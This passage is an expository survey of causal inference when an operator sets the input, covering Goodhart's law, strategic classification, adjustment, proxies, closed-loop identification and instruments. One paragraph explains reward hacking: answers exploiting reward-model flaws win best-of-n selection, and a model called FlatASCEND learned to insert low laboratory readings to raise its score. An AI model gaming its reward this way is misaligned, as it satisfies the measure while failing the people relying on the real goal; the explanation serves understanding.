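Even when the direction of an effect holds, its size can change a great deal. At Pinterest, a treatment that used notification badges raised daily users by 7% soon after it began but by only 2.5% later. At the music service Pandora, some effects of changing the number of ads more than doubled between two months and a year. Observational methods tested against Pandora's experiment often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, and sometimes the wrong sign, even with detailed controls.

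This is encouraging evidence for a narrow class of markers. The most successful marker was usually an early measurement of the outcome itself, such as this week's activity in place of activity six months later. An extra heartbeat is not an early measurement of death, so we can learn little about it from the Netflix record. Two months is also a short period for judging long-term outcomes, and Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. Their participants preferred markers learned from experiments, but many companies have too few long experiments to learn one. Some still found that biased observational markers usually led to the same decisions as the true outcome.

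### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version of *Goodhart's law* is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which this can happen:

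- *Regressional*: choosing cases with a high score also means choosing cases with lucky errors. If the goal and the error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, the chosen cases are on average only half as far above the mean on the goal as on the score.
- *Extremal*: choosing extreme scores leads into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, an instrument may understate wind speeds above the limit it was designed for.
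- *Causal*: the decision-maker's own action changes the relationship between the measure and the goal.
- *Adversarial*: other people with different aims change it. In a story from colonial India, officials paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward.

The example with S and A belongs to the causal variant. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of case *metric manipulation*, because the action sets the measure without changing the goal. Selecting on a measure can help even when intervening on it does not. An employer who hires the applicants with the best test scores will be somewhat disappointed, because luck contributed to those scores, but will still usually get better workers than by hiring at random. A tutor who gives an applicant the answers raises the score without making the applicant a better worker.

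The categories overlap. An adversarial failure can work through a causal one, as when cobra breeders manipulate the metric. A relationship can also weaken without any harm. If a teacher improves every pupil's general test-taking skills, two tests that depend on those skills may become less correlated even though the pupils do better on both.

Pushing a measure too far can do nothing for the goal or can harm it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls these the *weak* and *strong* forms of Goodhart's law. It proves that which form occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal, or how often very large gaps occur. When they are common enough, the highest scores may come mainly from errors in the measure.

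Reward models in machine learning have this problem. A *reward model* learns from people's judgements to score a system's answers, and developers then train the system to produce answers with high scores. Suppose one answer in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model and gets the top score despite being useless. If developers pick the highest-scoring of 10 answers, they have about a 1% chance of getting a useless one. If they pick from 10,000, they will almost certainly get one. Choosing from more answers then makes the result worse, as in the strong form of Goodhart's law. In a recent case, FlatASCEND's preference training failed when the model learned to insert low laboratory readings, which raised its score without achieving the goal.

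### Gaming and improvement

People who know how a model will judge them may change the features it measures. Computer scientists study this as *strategic classification*, which is closely related to performative prediction. Much early work treated every such change as cheating. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, instead ask whether the change also affects the quality the model is meant to predict.

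One example is a software company that favours job applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. Applicants respond by contributing more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the rule leads to *improvement*. If good engineers merely tend to contribute, the rule leads to *gaming*, and the applicants are no more skilled than before. Past records can show the same correlation between contributing and skill in both cases.

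Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a rule f produces as

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y]

A positive value means improvement, and any other value counts as gaming. Y is the true quality, not the model's prediction of it. Each person chooses the response with the largest gain in score minus its cost.

A decision rule that uses only effects of Y can still encourage people to improve Y. Suppose a company judges applicants only by a coding test. The score is an effect of skill, and an applicant can raise it by memorising answers or by learning to program. If memorising enough answers takes more work than learning, the test encourages learning. In Miller and colleagues' mathematical version, a rule that uses only an effect of Y produces improvement when changing that effect together with a cause of Y takes less effort than changing it alone. Predicting the result therefore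 requires knowing how much effort people's options take as well as what causes what.

Their main result is that anyone who can reliably design rules that produce improvement must already have solved a causal problem. Suppose a procedure takes data and a measure of how hard each variable is to change, and either returns a rule that produces improvement or reports that none exists. Suppose also that researchers know two variables, V and W, are directly linked but not which affects the other. They run the procedure with W as the quality to improve and V as the only variable people can change. If V causes W, the procedure must return a rule, because one exists. If W causes V, changing V cannot affect W, so the procedure must report that no rule exists. Repeating this for every linked pair reveals the direction of every arrow in the causal graph.

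Observational data generally cannot reveal all those directions, so no procedure can always design good incentives from such data alone. The proof assumes that some change to a cause will always improve its effect on average. This holds in many standard models but not all. For instance, if V makes W more variable without changing its average, no change in V will improve W on average.

Experiments can reveal the missing directions, so Miller and colleagues do not claim that good incentives are impossible. The company could, for example, pay a random half of its trainees to work on open-source projects and later test everyone's engineering skills by other means. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) presents a learning algorithm that accounts for both the changes people make to their features and the resulting changes in the true outcome.

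## Can recorded data correct for the operator's reasons?

If a shop's records include the information the manager used to set prices, an analyst can compare weeks in which that information was the same but the prices differed. The calculation is simple, but its result depends on which variables the records contain and which of them the analyst uses.

### The adjustment formula

Let Z be a set of recorded variables, such as starting glucose or whether there was a home game. The average outcome if somebody set X to x in every case is then

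E[Y | do(X=x)] = Σ_z E[Y | X=x, Z=z] · P(Z=z)

As with the insulin and hoodie tables, the analyst finds the average outcome at setting x within each kind of case, then weights each kind by its share of all cases. The formula is correct under two conditions:

- Z is a valid adjustment set. It is enough that, among cases with the same z, the operator's choice is unrelated to everything else that affects the outcome, and that no variable in Z is a consequence of that choice.
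- There is overlap, meaning that P(x | z) is above zero for every z that occurs. Otherwise the records contain no cases from which to calculate E[Y | X=x, Z=z].

Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues (2023), in *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making*, point out that data can test the overlap condition but not the absence of further confounders. They also note that the two conditions conflict. Adding variables makes it more plausible that no confounder is missing, but it also divides the cases more finely. Twenty yes-or-no variables define about a million kinds of case, and in many of them the operator will have chosen only one setting.

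Z does not have to include the confounder. If the manager judges demand only from a booking sheet, holding the sheet's figures fixed is enough, even if nobody recorded demand. Hünermund and Louw (2020), in *On the Nuisance of Control Variables in Causal Regression Analysis*, consider this approach more practical, because researchers often know the rules that decided who got a treatment but can rarely list everything that affects the outcome. They describe a study of a research training programme for young physicians at the US National Institutes of Health. Its researchers argued that interviewers chose applicants only on recorded facts, such as publications, honours and medical school. After adjusting for these, they estimated that taking part doubled the chance of a research career. The estimate would be too high if interviewers also favoured enthusiastic applicants, because the data did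 not include enthusiasm.

### Which variables to leave out

Putting every recorded variable into the regression is safe for Shalizi's homeowner, but not in general. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) uses 17 small causal graphs to show when adding a variable removes bias and when it creates bias. Its test uses *back-door paths*, which connect X to Y but begin with an arrow pointing into X. A valid adjustment set blocks all of these paths and leaves the causal paths open.

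Adjusting for consequences of the input usually distorts the estimate, as the smoking and lung disease example showed. Adjusting for a consequence of the outcome, such as a shop's next order to its warehouse, also distorts it.

Adjusting for a collider can bias an estimate even when the collider precedes the input. Suppose cautious doctors give more insulin and order more tests. Frail patients also get more tests and are more likely to die, but frailty does not affect the dose. Nothing confounds insulin and death here, but among patients who had many tests, those with less cautious doctors are more likely to be frail. An analyst who holds the number of tests fixed will therefore find that insulin seems to save lives.

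Adjusting for a variable that affects only the input can make existing confounding worse, which Cinelli and colleagues call *bias amplification*. In the running example, demand (U) raises both price and sales, the true effect of a one-dollar price increase on sales is −2, and the fitted slope is +2.8. Suppose price changes unrelated to demand have a variance of 0.25, of which head office's calendar of promotions accounts for 0.20. Holding the calendar fixed removes that part and leaves only 0.05, so the slope rises to −2 + 6/1.05 = +3.7, even further from the true effect. The common habit of adjusting for everything that predicts the input can therefore increase bias.

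The columns in a dataset aren't labeled as confounders or colliders, and Cinelli and colleagues conclude that an analyst needs knowledge of the causal structure to tell them apart.

### The other coefficients

Even when a regression correctly estimates the effect of one input, its coefficients for the control variables may not measure their effects. Hünermund and Louw show this with 10,000 simulated cases. A hidden factor raises both Z₁ and Z₂, Z₁ raises X, and X and Z₂ raise Y, with every effect equal to 1. Regressing Y on X and Z₁ gives 1.02 for X, which is right apart from sampling error. It gives 0.50 for Z₁, although Z₁ has no effect on Y once X is fixed. The coefficient reflects Z₂, which tends to be high when Z₁ is. In another of their simulations, a control whose true effect is +1 gets a coefficient of −0.52.

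This kind of misreading may be common. Hünermund and Louw found that 47% of the quantitative articles published in two leading management journals between 2015 and 2020 interpreted the coefficients of their controls.

A company therefore cannot fit one sales model and read each coefficient as the effect of changing that variable. Suppose its manager sets prices partly by watching visits to the website. The analyst should hold visits fixed when estimating the effect of price, but not when estimating the effect of advertising, because advertising works partly by bringing in visitors.

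### When the operator is an algorithm

It is hard to know everything a manager or doctor noticed before making a decision. When a program makes the decision, it depends only on the data the program received, and a company can log all of that data. The logged data are then a valid adjustment set, provided that the log is complete, it shows the values as they were at the time, and nobody overrides the program. Facebook's ad auctions do not meet the first condition because the platform does not keep every detail.

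A program that chooses partly at random can also log the probability of each choice. The analyst then doesn't need a model of the outcome, because

E[Y | do(X=x)] = average over all cases of [Y / P(x | z) if X was x, and 0 otherwise]

This method is called *inverse propensity weighting*. Suppose a program had produced the insulin table by treating patients above 250 mg/dL with a probability of 80% and the others with a probability of 20%. Of the treated patients, 240 in the first group and 10 in the second still had high glucose four hours later. Dividing each count by its group's probability of treatment gives 240/0.8 + 10/0.2 = 350 patients out of 1,000, the same 35% as before. Small probabilities make the estimate unstable, because a treated patient who had a 1% chance of treatment counts as 100 patients.

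Most programs do not choose at random. If a rule always gives insulin when blood glucose is above 180 mg/dL and never below, the analyst knows exactly why each patient was or was not treated, but P(x | z) is always 0 or 1, so there is no overlap. A model fitted to such a log will still predict the outcome for an untreated patient at 300, but only by extrapolating from patients below 180.

### Near a threshold

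Something can still be learned at the threshold itself. Patients with readings of 179 and 181 are almost alike, yet only the second gets insulin. In a *regression discontinuity design*, the analyst fits one curve to the outcomes below the threshold and another to those above it, and measures the gap where they meet:

effect at 180 = (limit of E[Y | z] from above) − (limit of E[Y | z] from below)

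If 30% of patients just below 180 have high glucose four hours later, compared with 22% of those just above, insulin lowers the risk by 8 percentage points for patients near 180. Applying this result to patients at 300 requires further assumptions.

The method assumes that, without the insulin, the outcome would change smoothly across the threshold. This fails if another treatment starts at the same reading, or if nurses hoping to avoid an injection repeat a test that comes out at 181. The rule also has to contain a jump. A bank that raises its interest rate smoothly with predicted risk has no threshold at which to compare similar applicants.

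### Albumin for sepsis

Doutreligne and colleagues tested adjustment on a question that randomised trials had already answered. When patients with sepsis need fluid through a drip, doctors usually give salt solutions called crystalloids and sometimes add albumin, a blood protein that should help keep the fluid in the bloodstream. Pooled trials had found no clear effect of albumin on deaths within 28 days (odds ratio 0.93, 95% interval 0.80 to 1.08).

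The researchers used MIMIC-IV, the hospital database on which FlatASCEND was trained. They report 18,121 patients (their tables add up to 18,421), of whom 3,559 received albumin within 24 hours. These patients were sicker in several ways; for example, 80% received vasopressors, compared with 42% of the others. But only 31% were emergency admissions, compared with 57% of the others, so the direction of the confounding was unclear.

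The full analysis adjusted for 24 variables and found no effect, in line with the trials. The researchers then removed some of the variables:

| Variables held fixed | Result |
|---|---|
| All 24 | Close to the trials |
| All except antibiotics | Almost unchanged |
| All except clinical measurements and severity scores | Sizeable bias |
| Only age, sex, race, insurance and emergency admission | Closest to no adjustment at all |

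The measurements matter most, presumably because doctors use them to decide whether to give albumin. Some confounders in the causal graph, which the researchers drew from medical knowledge, were not in the database. Severity scores and other recorded variables seem to have stood in for them well enough.

Design choices mattered as much. When the researchers counted patients as treated if they got albumin within 72 hours instead of 24, the immortal time bias described earlier made albumin look much more beneficial.

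The statistical method also changed the answer. The most reliable was a *doubly robust* estimator, which combines a model of the outcome with a model of the treatment decision. Let X be 1 for patients who got albumin and 0 for the others. Let μ₁(z) and μ₀(z) be the predicted outcomes with and without albumin, and p(z) the predicted probability of getting it. The estimated effect is the average over all patients of

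μ₁(z) − μ₀(z) + X·(Y − μ₁(z))/p(z) − (1 − X)·(Y − μ₀(z))/(1 − p(z))

The first two terms are the outcome model's estimate, and the remaining terms use the weights from the previous formula to correct its average error. The result is right in large samples if either the outcome model or the model behind the weights is right. With random forests, which can fit curved relationships, this estimator found no effect of albumin, but with linear models it suggested that albumin saves lives. A matching method with random forests gave an implausibly large effect.

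This is good evidence that hospital records can sometimes contain enough of the doctors' reasons to correct for them, but weaker evidence that an analyst would know when they do. The researchers could recognise the better methods because they knew the trials' answer. An analyst without a trial would have had several conflicting estimates. The subgroup results show this difficulty. One of the final models found that albumin helps patients with septic shock, men, and people over 60. Another put the effect on the same side of zero in every subgroup, which is inconsistent with an average effect of zero. An earlier trial supports the finding for septic shock, but the findings for men and people over 60 have less support.

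### One imperfect record

Records often contain only a rough measurement of what the operator knew. Suppose the shop has no record of demand, but a camera counts people in the street outside. Let the count, suitably scaled, be W = U + m, where m is noise with variance v. A regression of sales on price and W gives a price slope of

−2 + 24/(5 + 1/v)

If v is 1, the noise varies as much as demand, and the slope falls only from +2.8 to +2. Demand still differs among weeks with the same count, and the manager still charges more when demand is high.

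The slope has the right sign only if v is below 1/7, which means that demand must account for more than 87.5% of the variance in the count. For the slope to be within 10% of the true value, v must be below 1/115. These limits are strict because the price is already a very accurate signal of demand, with a noise variance of only 0.25, so a rougher measurement adds little information.

An analyst who knows v from a separate study can correct for the noise exactly. In this example, subtracting v from the variance of the count gives the variance of demand, and the count's covariances with price and sales equal demand's. Without such a study, one imperfect record is not enough to make this correction.

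### Two imperfect records

A second record with independent errors can solve the problem. Suppose the shop also knows how many hotel rooms in the town are occupied. Call this Z = U + m₂, and let both records have a noise variance of 1. The analyst first predicts the street count from the price and the hotel figure. The noise in the street count is unrelated to both, so the best prediction of the count is also the best prediction of demand:

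Ŵ = E[W | X, Z] = E[U | X, Z] = (2/3)X + (1/6)Z

The analyst then regresses sales on the price and this prediction. Since sales equal −2X + 6U plus noise,

E[Y | X, Z] = −2X + 6·E[U | X, Z] = −2X + 6Ŵ

The coefficient on price is −2, the true effect. Neither record has to measure demand on a known scale. If the street count rose by k for each unit of demand, the coefficient on Ŵ would be 6/k, but the coefficient on price would still be −2.

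Statisticians call this approach *proximal causal inference*. Manabu Kuroki and Judea Pearl derived conditions in 2014 under which confounder proxies can restore a causal effect, with or without outside information about their errors. Wang Miao and co-authors gave a more general result in 2018, and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen and co-authors developed it into a wider framework. Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, state the general version. The analyst looks for a *bridge function* h that satisfies

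E[Y | X=x, Z=z] = E[h(W, x) | X=x, Z=z]

for every x and z. The answer is then E[Y | do(X=x)] = E[h(W, x)]. In the shop, h(W, x) = −2x + 6W. Besides the existence of such a function, the method relies on conditions of two kinds:

- *Exclusion*: once demand and price are fixed, the hotel figure carries no further information about sales. Once demand is fixed, the street count is unrelated to both the price and the hotel figure. The manager may look at the hotel figure when setting the price, but the price must not affect the street count.
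- *Completeness*: every difference in demand that matters must leave a trace in the hotel figure. Formally, if a function g satisfies E[g(U) | x, z] = 0 for every z, then g must be zero. A record that says only "busy" or "quiet" fails this condition if demand can be weak, normal or strong.

Exclusion is a demanding condition. Suppose a local festival adds to both the street count and the hotel figure without bringing in customers. If this gives the two errors a correlation of 0.1, the estimated price effect is −0.4 instead of −2. If the correlation is above 1/7, the estimate has the wrong sign again.

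The method also needs a lot of data. With demand recorded exactly, 100 weeks of data gave the price coefficient a standard error of 0.2. With the two noisy records, the same precision takes 18,500 weeks, or about 356 years. A chain of 500 shops could collect that much data in 37 weeks, but only if customers respond to price the same way at every shop.

### How strong would a missing reason have to be?

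If the records may lack some of the operator's reasons, an analyst can ask how much the missing ones could change the answer. This is *sensitivity analysis*. Doutreligne and colleagues recommend a version by Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett, who express the bias in a linear regression through two shares. One, R²_X, is the share of the input's variance that the missing confounder explains. The other, R²_Y, is the share it explains of the outcome's variance that remains after fitting the input. The size of the bias is

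(s_Y / s_X) · √(R²_Y · R²_X / (1 − R²_X))

where s_X is the standard deviation of the input and s_Y is that of the unexplained part of the outcome. If the regression includes controls, every quantity refers to what the controls leave unexplained.

In the shop, s_Y/s_X is about 2.56. For the whole slope of +2.8 to be bias, a confounder could explain about 65% of the variance in price and the same share of the remaining variance in sales. Demand explains 80% and 88% respectively, which is enough to turn a slope of −2 into +2.8. An analyst who thought 65% was implausibly high could therefore wrongly trust the positive slope.

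Analysts must therefore judge how strong the missing reason could plausibly be, and they often do so by comparing it with the strongest variable they recorded. For a controlled input, this comparison can understate the missing reason's strength, because the operator's main reason for choosing a setting may explain most of the variation in that setting.

An analyst can also bound the effect without assuming anything about the missing reasons. Suppose the insulin table had not listed starting glucose. Of the 500 treated patients, 250 had high glucose later, and nobody knows how the other 500 patients would have fared with insulin. If all 1,000 had received it, between 250 and 750 would have had high glucose later. If none had received it, the same reasoning gives between 170 and 670. The effect of insulin therefore lies between a reduction of 42 percentage points and an increase of 58. For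 a yes-or-no treatment and outcome, such bounds always span 100 points and include zero, so they cannot establish the direction of the effect by themselves.

### Pretrained causal estimators

Since 2025, several research groups have tried to replace these separate methods with one pretrained model. They build on *prior-data fitted networks* (PFNs), which learn from millions of simulated datasets. A PFN takes an entire new dataset as input and returns predictions without further training. TabPFN, the best-known example, makes ordinary predictions from tables.

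In *Do-PFN*, Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the results of interventions. Each training step draws a random causal model and generates a set of records from it. It then sets a yes-or-no treatment in the same model and scores the network on how well it predicts the resulting outcomes from the records alone. The user does not supply a causal graph. In six kinds of simulated problem, Do-PFN performed about as well as methods that had the true graph.

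Do-PFN cannot distinguish the two shops described earlier, whose price and sales records have the same distribution although price has opposite effects. At best, it can report both possibilities, weighted by how often each kind of shop appeared in its training. Robertson and colleagues prove that training brings the network as close as possible to the right answers on average across the simulated models, but they acknowledge that this does not make every effect estimable. When they hid a confounder in simulated problems, Do-PFN reported wide, well-calibrated uncertainty, but a real operator may behave differently from the simulated ones. Their two tests with real datasets do not show whether the calibration holds for real operators, because the "true" effects came from simulations based on an accepted causal graph.

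Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025), in *CausalPFN*, instead trained only on simulated data in which the recorded variables account for all confounding and there is overlap. They prove that, under mild conditions, the ideal estimates converge to the truth as records accumulate if and only if the simulations exclude cases in which the records leave the effect undetermined. Across 310 benchmark tasks, CausalPFN had the best average rank at estimating how effects differ between individuals. The analyst doesn't have to choose an estimator, but still has to know that no confounder is missing. *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025), which introduces a third model, CausalFM, explicitly leaves such judgments to the user's knowledge of the field, including whether a variable is a valid instrument.

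Jung and colleagues compared the three models in 40 simulated worlds. They kept each world's data and true effects the same and changed only which extra columns the models received, such as the confounder or two proxies for it. None of the three was best throughout, but TabPFN combined with an explicit causal formula had the lowest error both when the confounder was included and when only the two proxies were. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CausalPFN and Do-PFN, which received the proxies as ordinary columns with no indication of their role.

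The researchers also made some changes to the worlds that should alter the estimates and some that should not. CausalPFN's estimates changed when the researchers reversed the confounder's influence on the outcome, even though the treatment effect stayed the same. When they doubled the treatment effect, Do-PFN's estimates did not change accordingly.

On partly simulated benchmarks, in which the recorded variables account for all confounding, the mean squared errors in individual effects were:

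| Method | ACIC 2016 | LaLonde-PSID (millions) | LaLonde-CPS (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 3.2 | 44 | 11 |
| Do-PFN | 31.5 | 373 | 81 |
| CausalFM | 23.6 | 423 | 86 |
| TabPFN with a doubly robust formula | 1.2 | 43 | 15 |
| TabPFN with another formula (X-learner) | 1.1 | 456 | 145 |

The errors varied widely between repetitions, so small differences mean little. The last two rows use the same network, but their errors on the LaLonde data differ about tenfold, so the choice of causal formula matters even with a good predictor.

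Other work also favours combining the two. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) reports that existing PFNs can underestimate confounding because of what they learned from their simulations, even when the confounders are in the data. It proposes a correction. Weckstein (2026), in *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?*, used PFNs only to supply the outcome and treatment models inside doubly robust estimators. In complex simulated settings, they beat all the conventional methods tested in accuracy and in measuring uncertainty, though the work has not yet been peer reviewed.

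Jung and colleagues used data from three real randomised trials, but only to check whether the models estimated an effect on outcomes measured before treatment began, where the true effect is zero. Because the treatments were assigned at random, this check can reveal false alarms but not whether a model can correct for an operator's unrecorded reasons. A harder test would be to run the models on observational records like those from Facebook's advertising and compare their estimates with the experimental results.

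## What does deliberate variation in the input add?

The corrections in the previous section depend on records of what the operator knew. If the operator also varies the input at random, an analyst can measure the input's effect without those records, because the random changes don't depend on the confounder.

Full randomisation, as in a clinical trial, makes E[Y | X=x] equal to E[Y | do(X=x)], but it removes the operator's judgement. A shop that sets its prices at random cannot choose to charge more in busy weeks. The shop could instead let the manager set each price, then add a small random amount to it. Engineers call a known signal of this kind *excitation*.

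### A random addition to the price

In the running example, the true effect of a dollar on the price is −2 (200 fewer sales) and the fitted slope is +2.8. Suppose the shop now adds a random amount r to the manager's price, with a variance of 0.1 (a standard deviation of about 32 cents):

X = U + e + r

Y = −2X + 6U + n

Since r is unrelated to U, e and n, its covariance with the price is 0.1 and its covariance with sales is −0.2. Therefore

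cov(r, Y) / cov(r, X) = −2

An ordinary regression of sales on price would still give +2.4, because most of the variation in price comes from the manager. The analyst has to use the record of r instead. The manager's own errors, e, are just as random, but the analyst can't use them because nobody recorded them.

The estimate is correct on average but imprecise. Demand and noise together contribute 37 to the variance of sales, so the standard error after n weeks is √(37/0.1)/√n, or about 19.2/√n. Reducing it to 0.2 would take 9,250 weeks, or about 177 years. A chain of 500 similar shops would need 18.5 weeks.

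The shop needs fewer weeks of data if it also uses the price the manager had planned, which it can calculate as X − r because it knows both r and the final price X. The planned price reflects much of what the manager knew about demand. Among weeks with the same planned price, the unexplained variance of sales is 8.2 instead of 37, so a regression of sales on r and the planned price needs only 2,050 weeks.

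Random prices also cost money. If the shop sells q units at a margin of m dollars, then raising the price by d dollars in one week and lowering it by d in another gives an average profit of

½(m + d)(q − 200d) + ½(m − d)(q + 200d) = mq − 200d²

With a variance of 0.1, the average loss is $20 a week. The table compares several ways of reaching a standard error of 0.2.

| Design | Weeks | Cost per week | Total cost |
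|---|---|---|---|
| Random prices replace the manager's (same variance, 1.25) | 740 | $600 | $444,000 |
| Random addition, variance 0.1, ratio of covariances | 9,250 | $20 | $185,000 |
| Random addition, variance 0.1, planned price held fixed | 2,050 | $20 | $41,000 |
| Random addition, variance 1, planned price held fixed | 205 | $200 | $41,000 |

Full randomisation is expensive here because prices no longer rise in busy weeks. The experiment would take 164 weeks and cost about $98,000, even if the manager kept recording the price he would have chosen and the analyst controlled for it.

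The last two rows have the same total cost because larger random changes raise the weekly loss and shorten the experiment in the same proportion. A shop that can tolerate larger changes should therefore prefer them, since it gets its answer sooner. This holds only while demand is linear and customers do not resent the changes. In a hospital or a chemical plant, a large change may be dangerous. *Adaptive Control* (2024) notes that permanent excitation is not always feasible or desirable. Engineers often use excitation only at startup, and some schemes add it only when the output is far from its target.

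### Closed-loop identification

Control engineers have long studied *closed-loop identification*, which means learning about a system while a controller is running it. Enqvist, in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, gives three reasons for leaving the controller on: the system may be unstable without it, interrupting normal operation may cost too much, or the feedback may be part of the system.

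In its simplest form, leaving out delays, the problem is

Y = GX + V

X = r − FY

Here G is the effect of the input, V is everything else that moves the outcome, F is how strongly the controller responds to the outcome, and r is the added signal. The controller's response makes X depend on V, so a regression of Y on X gives

slope = [G·var(r) − F·var(V)] / [var(r) + F²·var(V)]

This is a weighted average of the true effect G and −1/F, which depends only on the controller. Suppose G is −2 and the manager adds 50 cents for every 100 extra sales (F = −0.5). Without the added signal r, the slope is +2, which is the inverse of the manager's rule. If the variance of r is a quarter of that of V, G and −1/F have equal weight and the slope is zero.

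Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Closed-Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data*, found the same averaging in power grids, where engineers want to know how the current a customer draws depends on the voltage. The measured relationship describes the customer's equipment when the disturbances come from outside it, and the rest of the grid when they come from inside. Engineers have usually relied on large outside disturbances such as faults, so ignoring the feedback did little harm. Ignoring it matters much more with the small everyday fluctuations that are easier to collect.

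Engineers divide the remedies into three groups:

| Method | Signals used | What the analyst must know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | X and Y | How disturbances develop over time | Bias if the noise model is too simple |
| Indirect | r and Y | The controller | Errors about the controller carry over |
| Joint input-output | r, X and Y | Neither of these | Usually less precise than the direct method |

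The direct method ignores the feedback and predicts the outcome from past inputs and outcomes. It can work because a controller reacts to a disturbance only after it appears. If the model correctly predicts the part of today's disturbance that follows from earlier ones, the controller cannot have reacted to the rest when it set the input, because the rest is new. In Enqvist's example with 10,000 samples, a model with the right equation for the system but a simplified noise model gave a biased estimate, and adding the right noise structure made it accurate.

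The indirect method first estimates the effect of r on Y, which is G/(1 + GF), and then solves for G. In the shop, adding a random dollar lowers sales by 100, so the effect is −1, and G = −1/(1 − 0.5) = −2. If the analyst wrongly thinks the manager adds 40 cents per 100 sales instead of 50, the estimate of G is −1.67. Enqvist warns that even a limit on the controller's output can cause such an error.

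The joint method also measures the effect of r on X. When a random dollar added to the price lowers sales, the manager takes 50 cents off, so the price ends up only 50 cents higher. Dividing the effect of r on sales, −1, by 0.5 gives −2 without any knowledge of the manager's rule. This is the ratio of covariances above.

### When the data are informative enough

A controller that follows its rule exactly can leave the effect undetermined, as the homeowner who made no errors did. Suppose next week's sales depend on this week's sales and price:

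Y(next week) = 0.9Y − 2X + noise

If the manager always sets X = 0.2Y, this becomes 0.5Y plus noise. The records would look the same if the price had no effect and sales moved halfway back to normal each week.

A more complicated rule can help the analyst separate the two effects. If the manager also reacts to last week's sales, the price varies among weeks with the same current sales. Gevers, Bazanella and Mišković, in *Informative data*, work out how complicated the controller must be, relative to the model, for natural noise to be enough. If the controller is too simple, the size of the shortfall determines how many frequencies the added signal must contain. But learning without an added signal depends on the assumed form of the model. In the shop, it works only if last week's sales have no direct effect on next week's.

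*Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification* (Abdalmoaty and Smith, 2024) shows that estimates are poor at the frequencies where the controller works well. If feedback reduces disturbances to a tenth of their size, it also reduces the added signal's effect on the input to a tenth, so the standard error is about ten times what the same signal would give without feedback.

In a network of connected systems, the signals must also enter in the right places. *Identifiability of linear dynamic networks* (Weerts, Van den Hof and Dankers, 2016) therefore separates two questions: whether signals entering at given points could ever distinguish the possible models, and whether the actual signals vary enough to do so.

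Some decisions don't require a full model. In *Data informativity*, van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2019) prove that some control problems can be solved even when the data fit many different systems. For example, the manager's records show that the current rule halves any deviation in sales each week, so the owner knows the rule keeps sales stable, even without knowing how price affects them. But the owner could not use the same records to choose a better rule.

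### Recent methods that use excitation

In *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models*, Al-Tawaha, Jin and Aljanaideh (2026) extend the ratio of covariances to linear systems whose input affects the outcome over many time steps. The analyst needs data on the input, the outcome and the added signal, but does not need to know the controller. The method works even if the system would be unstable without the controller. They prove that the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations, and grows when the added signal has little independent influence on the input. A controller that keeps the system stable can therefore still increase the number of observations needed for an accurate estimate.

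In their simulation of an unstable system, the method had the smallest error at all four noise levels, even though they gave the two competing methods the system's true complexity. They used ordinary least squares in their examples with real data, from a hair dryer and the arm of a CD player, so those examples do not test the correction for feedback.

Neural networks can represent nonlinear systems, but some bias from feedback remains. Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, build the known controller into the network. Their indirect version predicts the outcome from the added signal alone. This reduces the bias to second order, so halving the noise cuts the bias to about a quarter. The bias disappears only in linear systems.

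They tested the networks on a simulated robot, scoring predictions so that 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average. On inputs that did not come from the controller, which are the important ones here, the direct version's score fell from 82.9 to −7.0 as measurement noise rose from its lowest to its highest level, while the indirect version's fell from 86.7 to 60.9.

Another of their tests had no measurement noise, but the added signal was weak. The direct version passed a test with the controller running but scored −28 without it. As with the shop's held-out weeks, testing under the old policy did not reveal the problem. When the added signal was stronger, the gap between the methods closed.

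### Instruments that nobody planned

Most operators do not add random signals, so analysts look for variation that arose for some unrelated reason. An *instrument* is a variable Z that an analyst can use in place of r. It must meet three conditions:

- It affects the input.
- It is unrelated to the confounders.
- It affects the outcome only through the input.

The effect is then cov(Z, Y)/cov(Z, X), as before. Suppose the shop's wholesale cost rises by a dollar, the manager adds 50 cents to the price, and sales fall by 100. The estimated effect is −100/0.5 = −200 sales per dollar of price.

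Data can confirm the first condition but usually not the other two. Suppose the higher wholesale cost also leads a rival shop to raise its prices, and 40 buyers switch to this one. Sales then fall by only 60, and the estimate is −1.2. A small violation distorts the estimate more when the instrument moves the input less. If the manager had passed on only 5 cents of the increase, sales would have risen by 30 (10 lost and 40 gained), and the estimate would have been +6.

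Such *weak instruments* cause trouble even when they are valid. The denominator of the ratio is close to zero, so chance variation can change the estimate enormously. Abdalmoaty and Smith note that the variance of such ratios can be infinite. The estimates also tend to be biased towards the ordinary, confounded slope. In 1995, John Bound, David Jaeger and Regina Baker re-examined a study that used quarter of birth as an instrument for years of schooling. When they replaced the real birth quarters with random numbers, they still got plausible-looking estimates and standard errors.

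Economists measure an instrument's strength with the F statistic from a regression of the input on the instrument. A common rule of thumb, from Douglas Staiger and James Stock, is that F should be at least 10. For the random price addition, F would be only about 9 after 100 weeks. David Lee and co-authors showed in 2022 that the usual 95% interval is guaranteed to be reliable only if F is above about 105.

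The Anderson–Rubin test (1949) remains valid with weak instruments. The analyst tries each possible effect b and keeps those for which Y − bX shows no detectable relationship with Z. If the instrument is very weak, the analyst may keep every value, which is the correct result when the data can't narrow down the effect.

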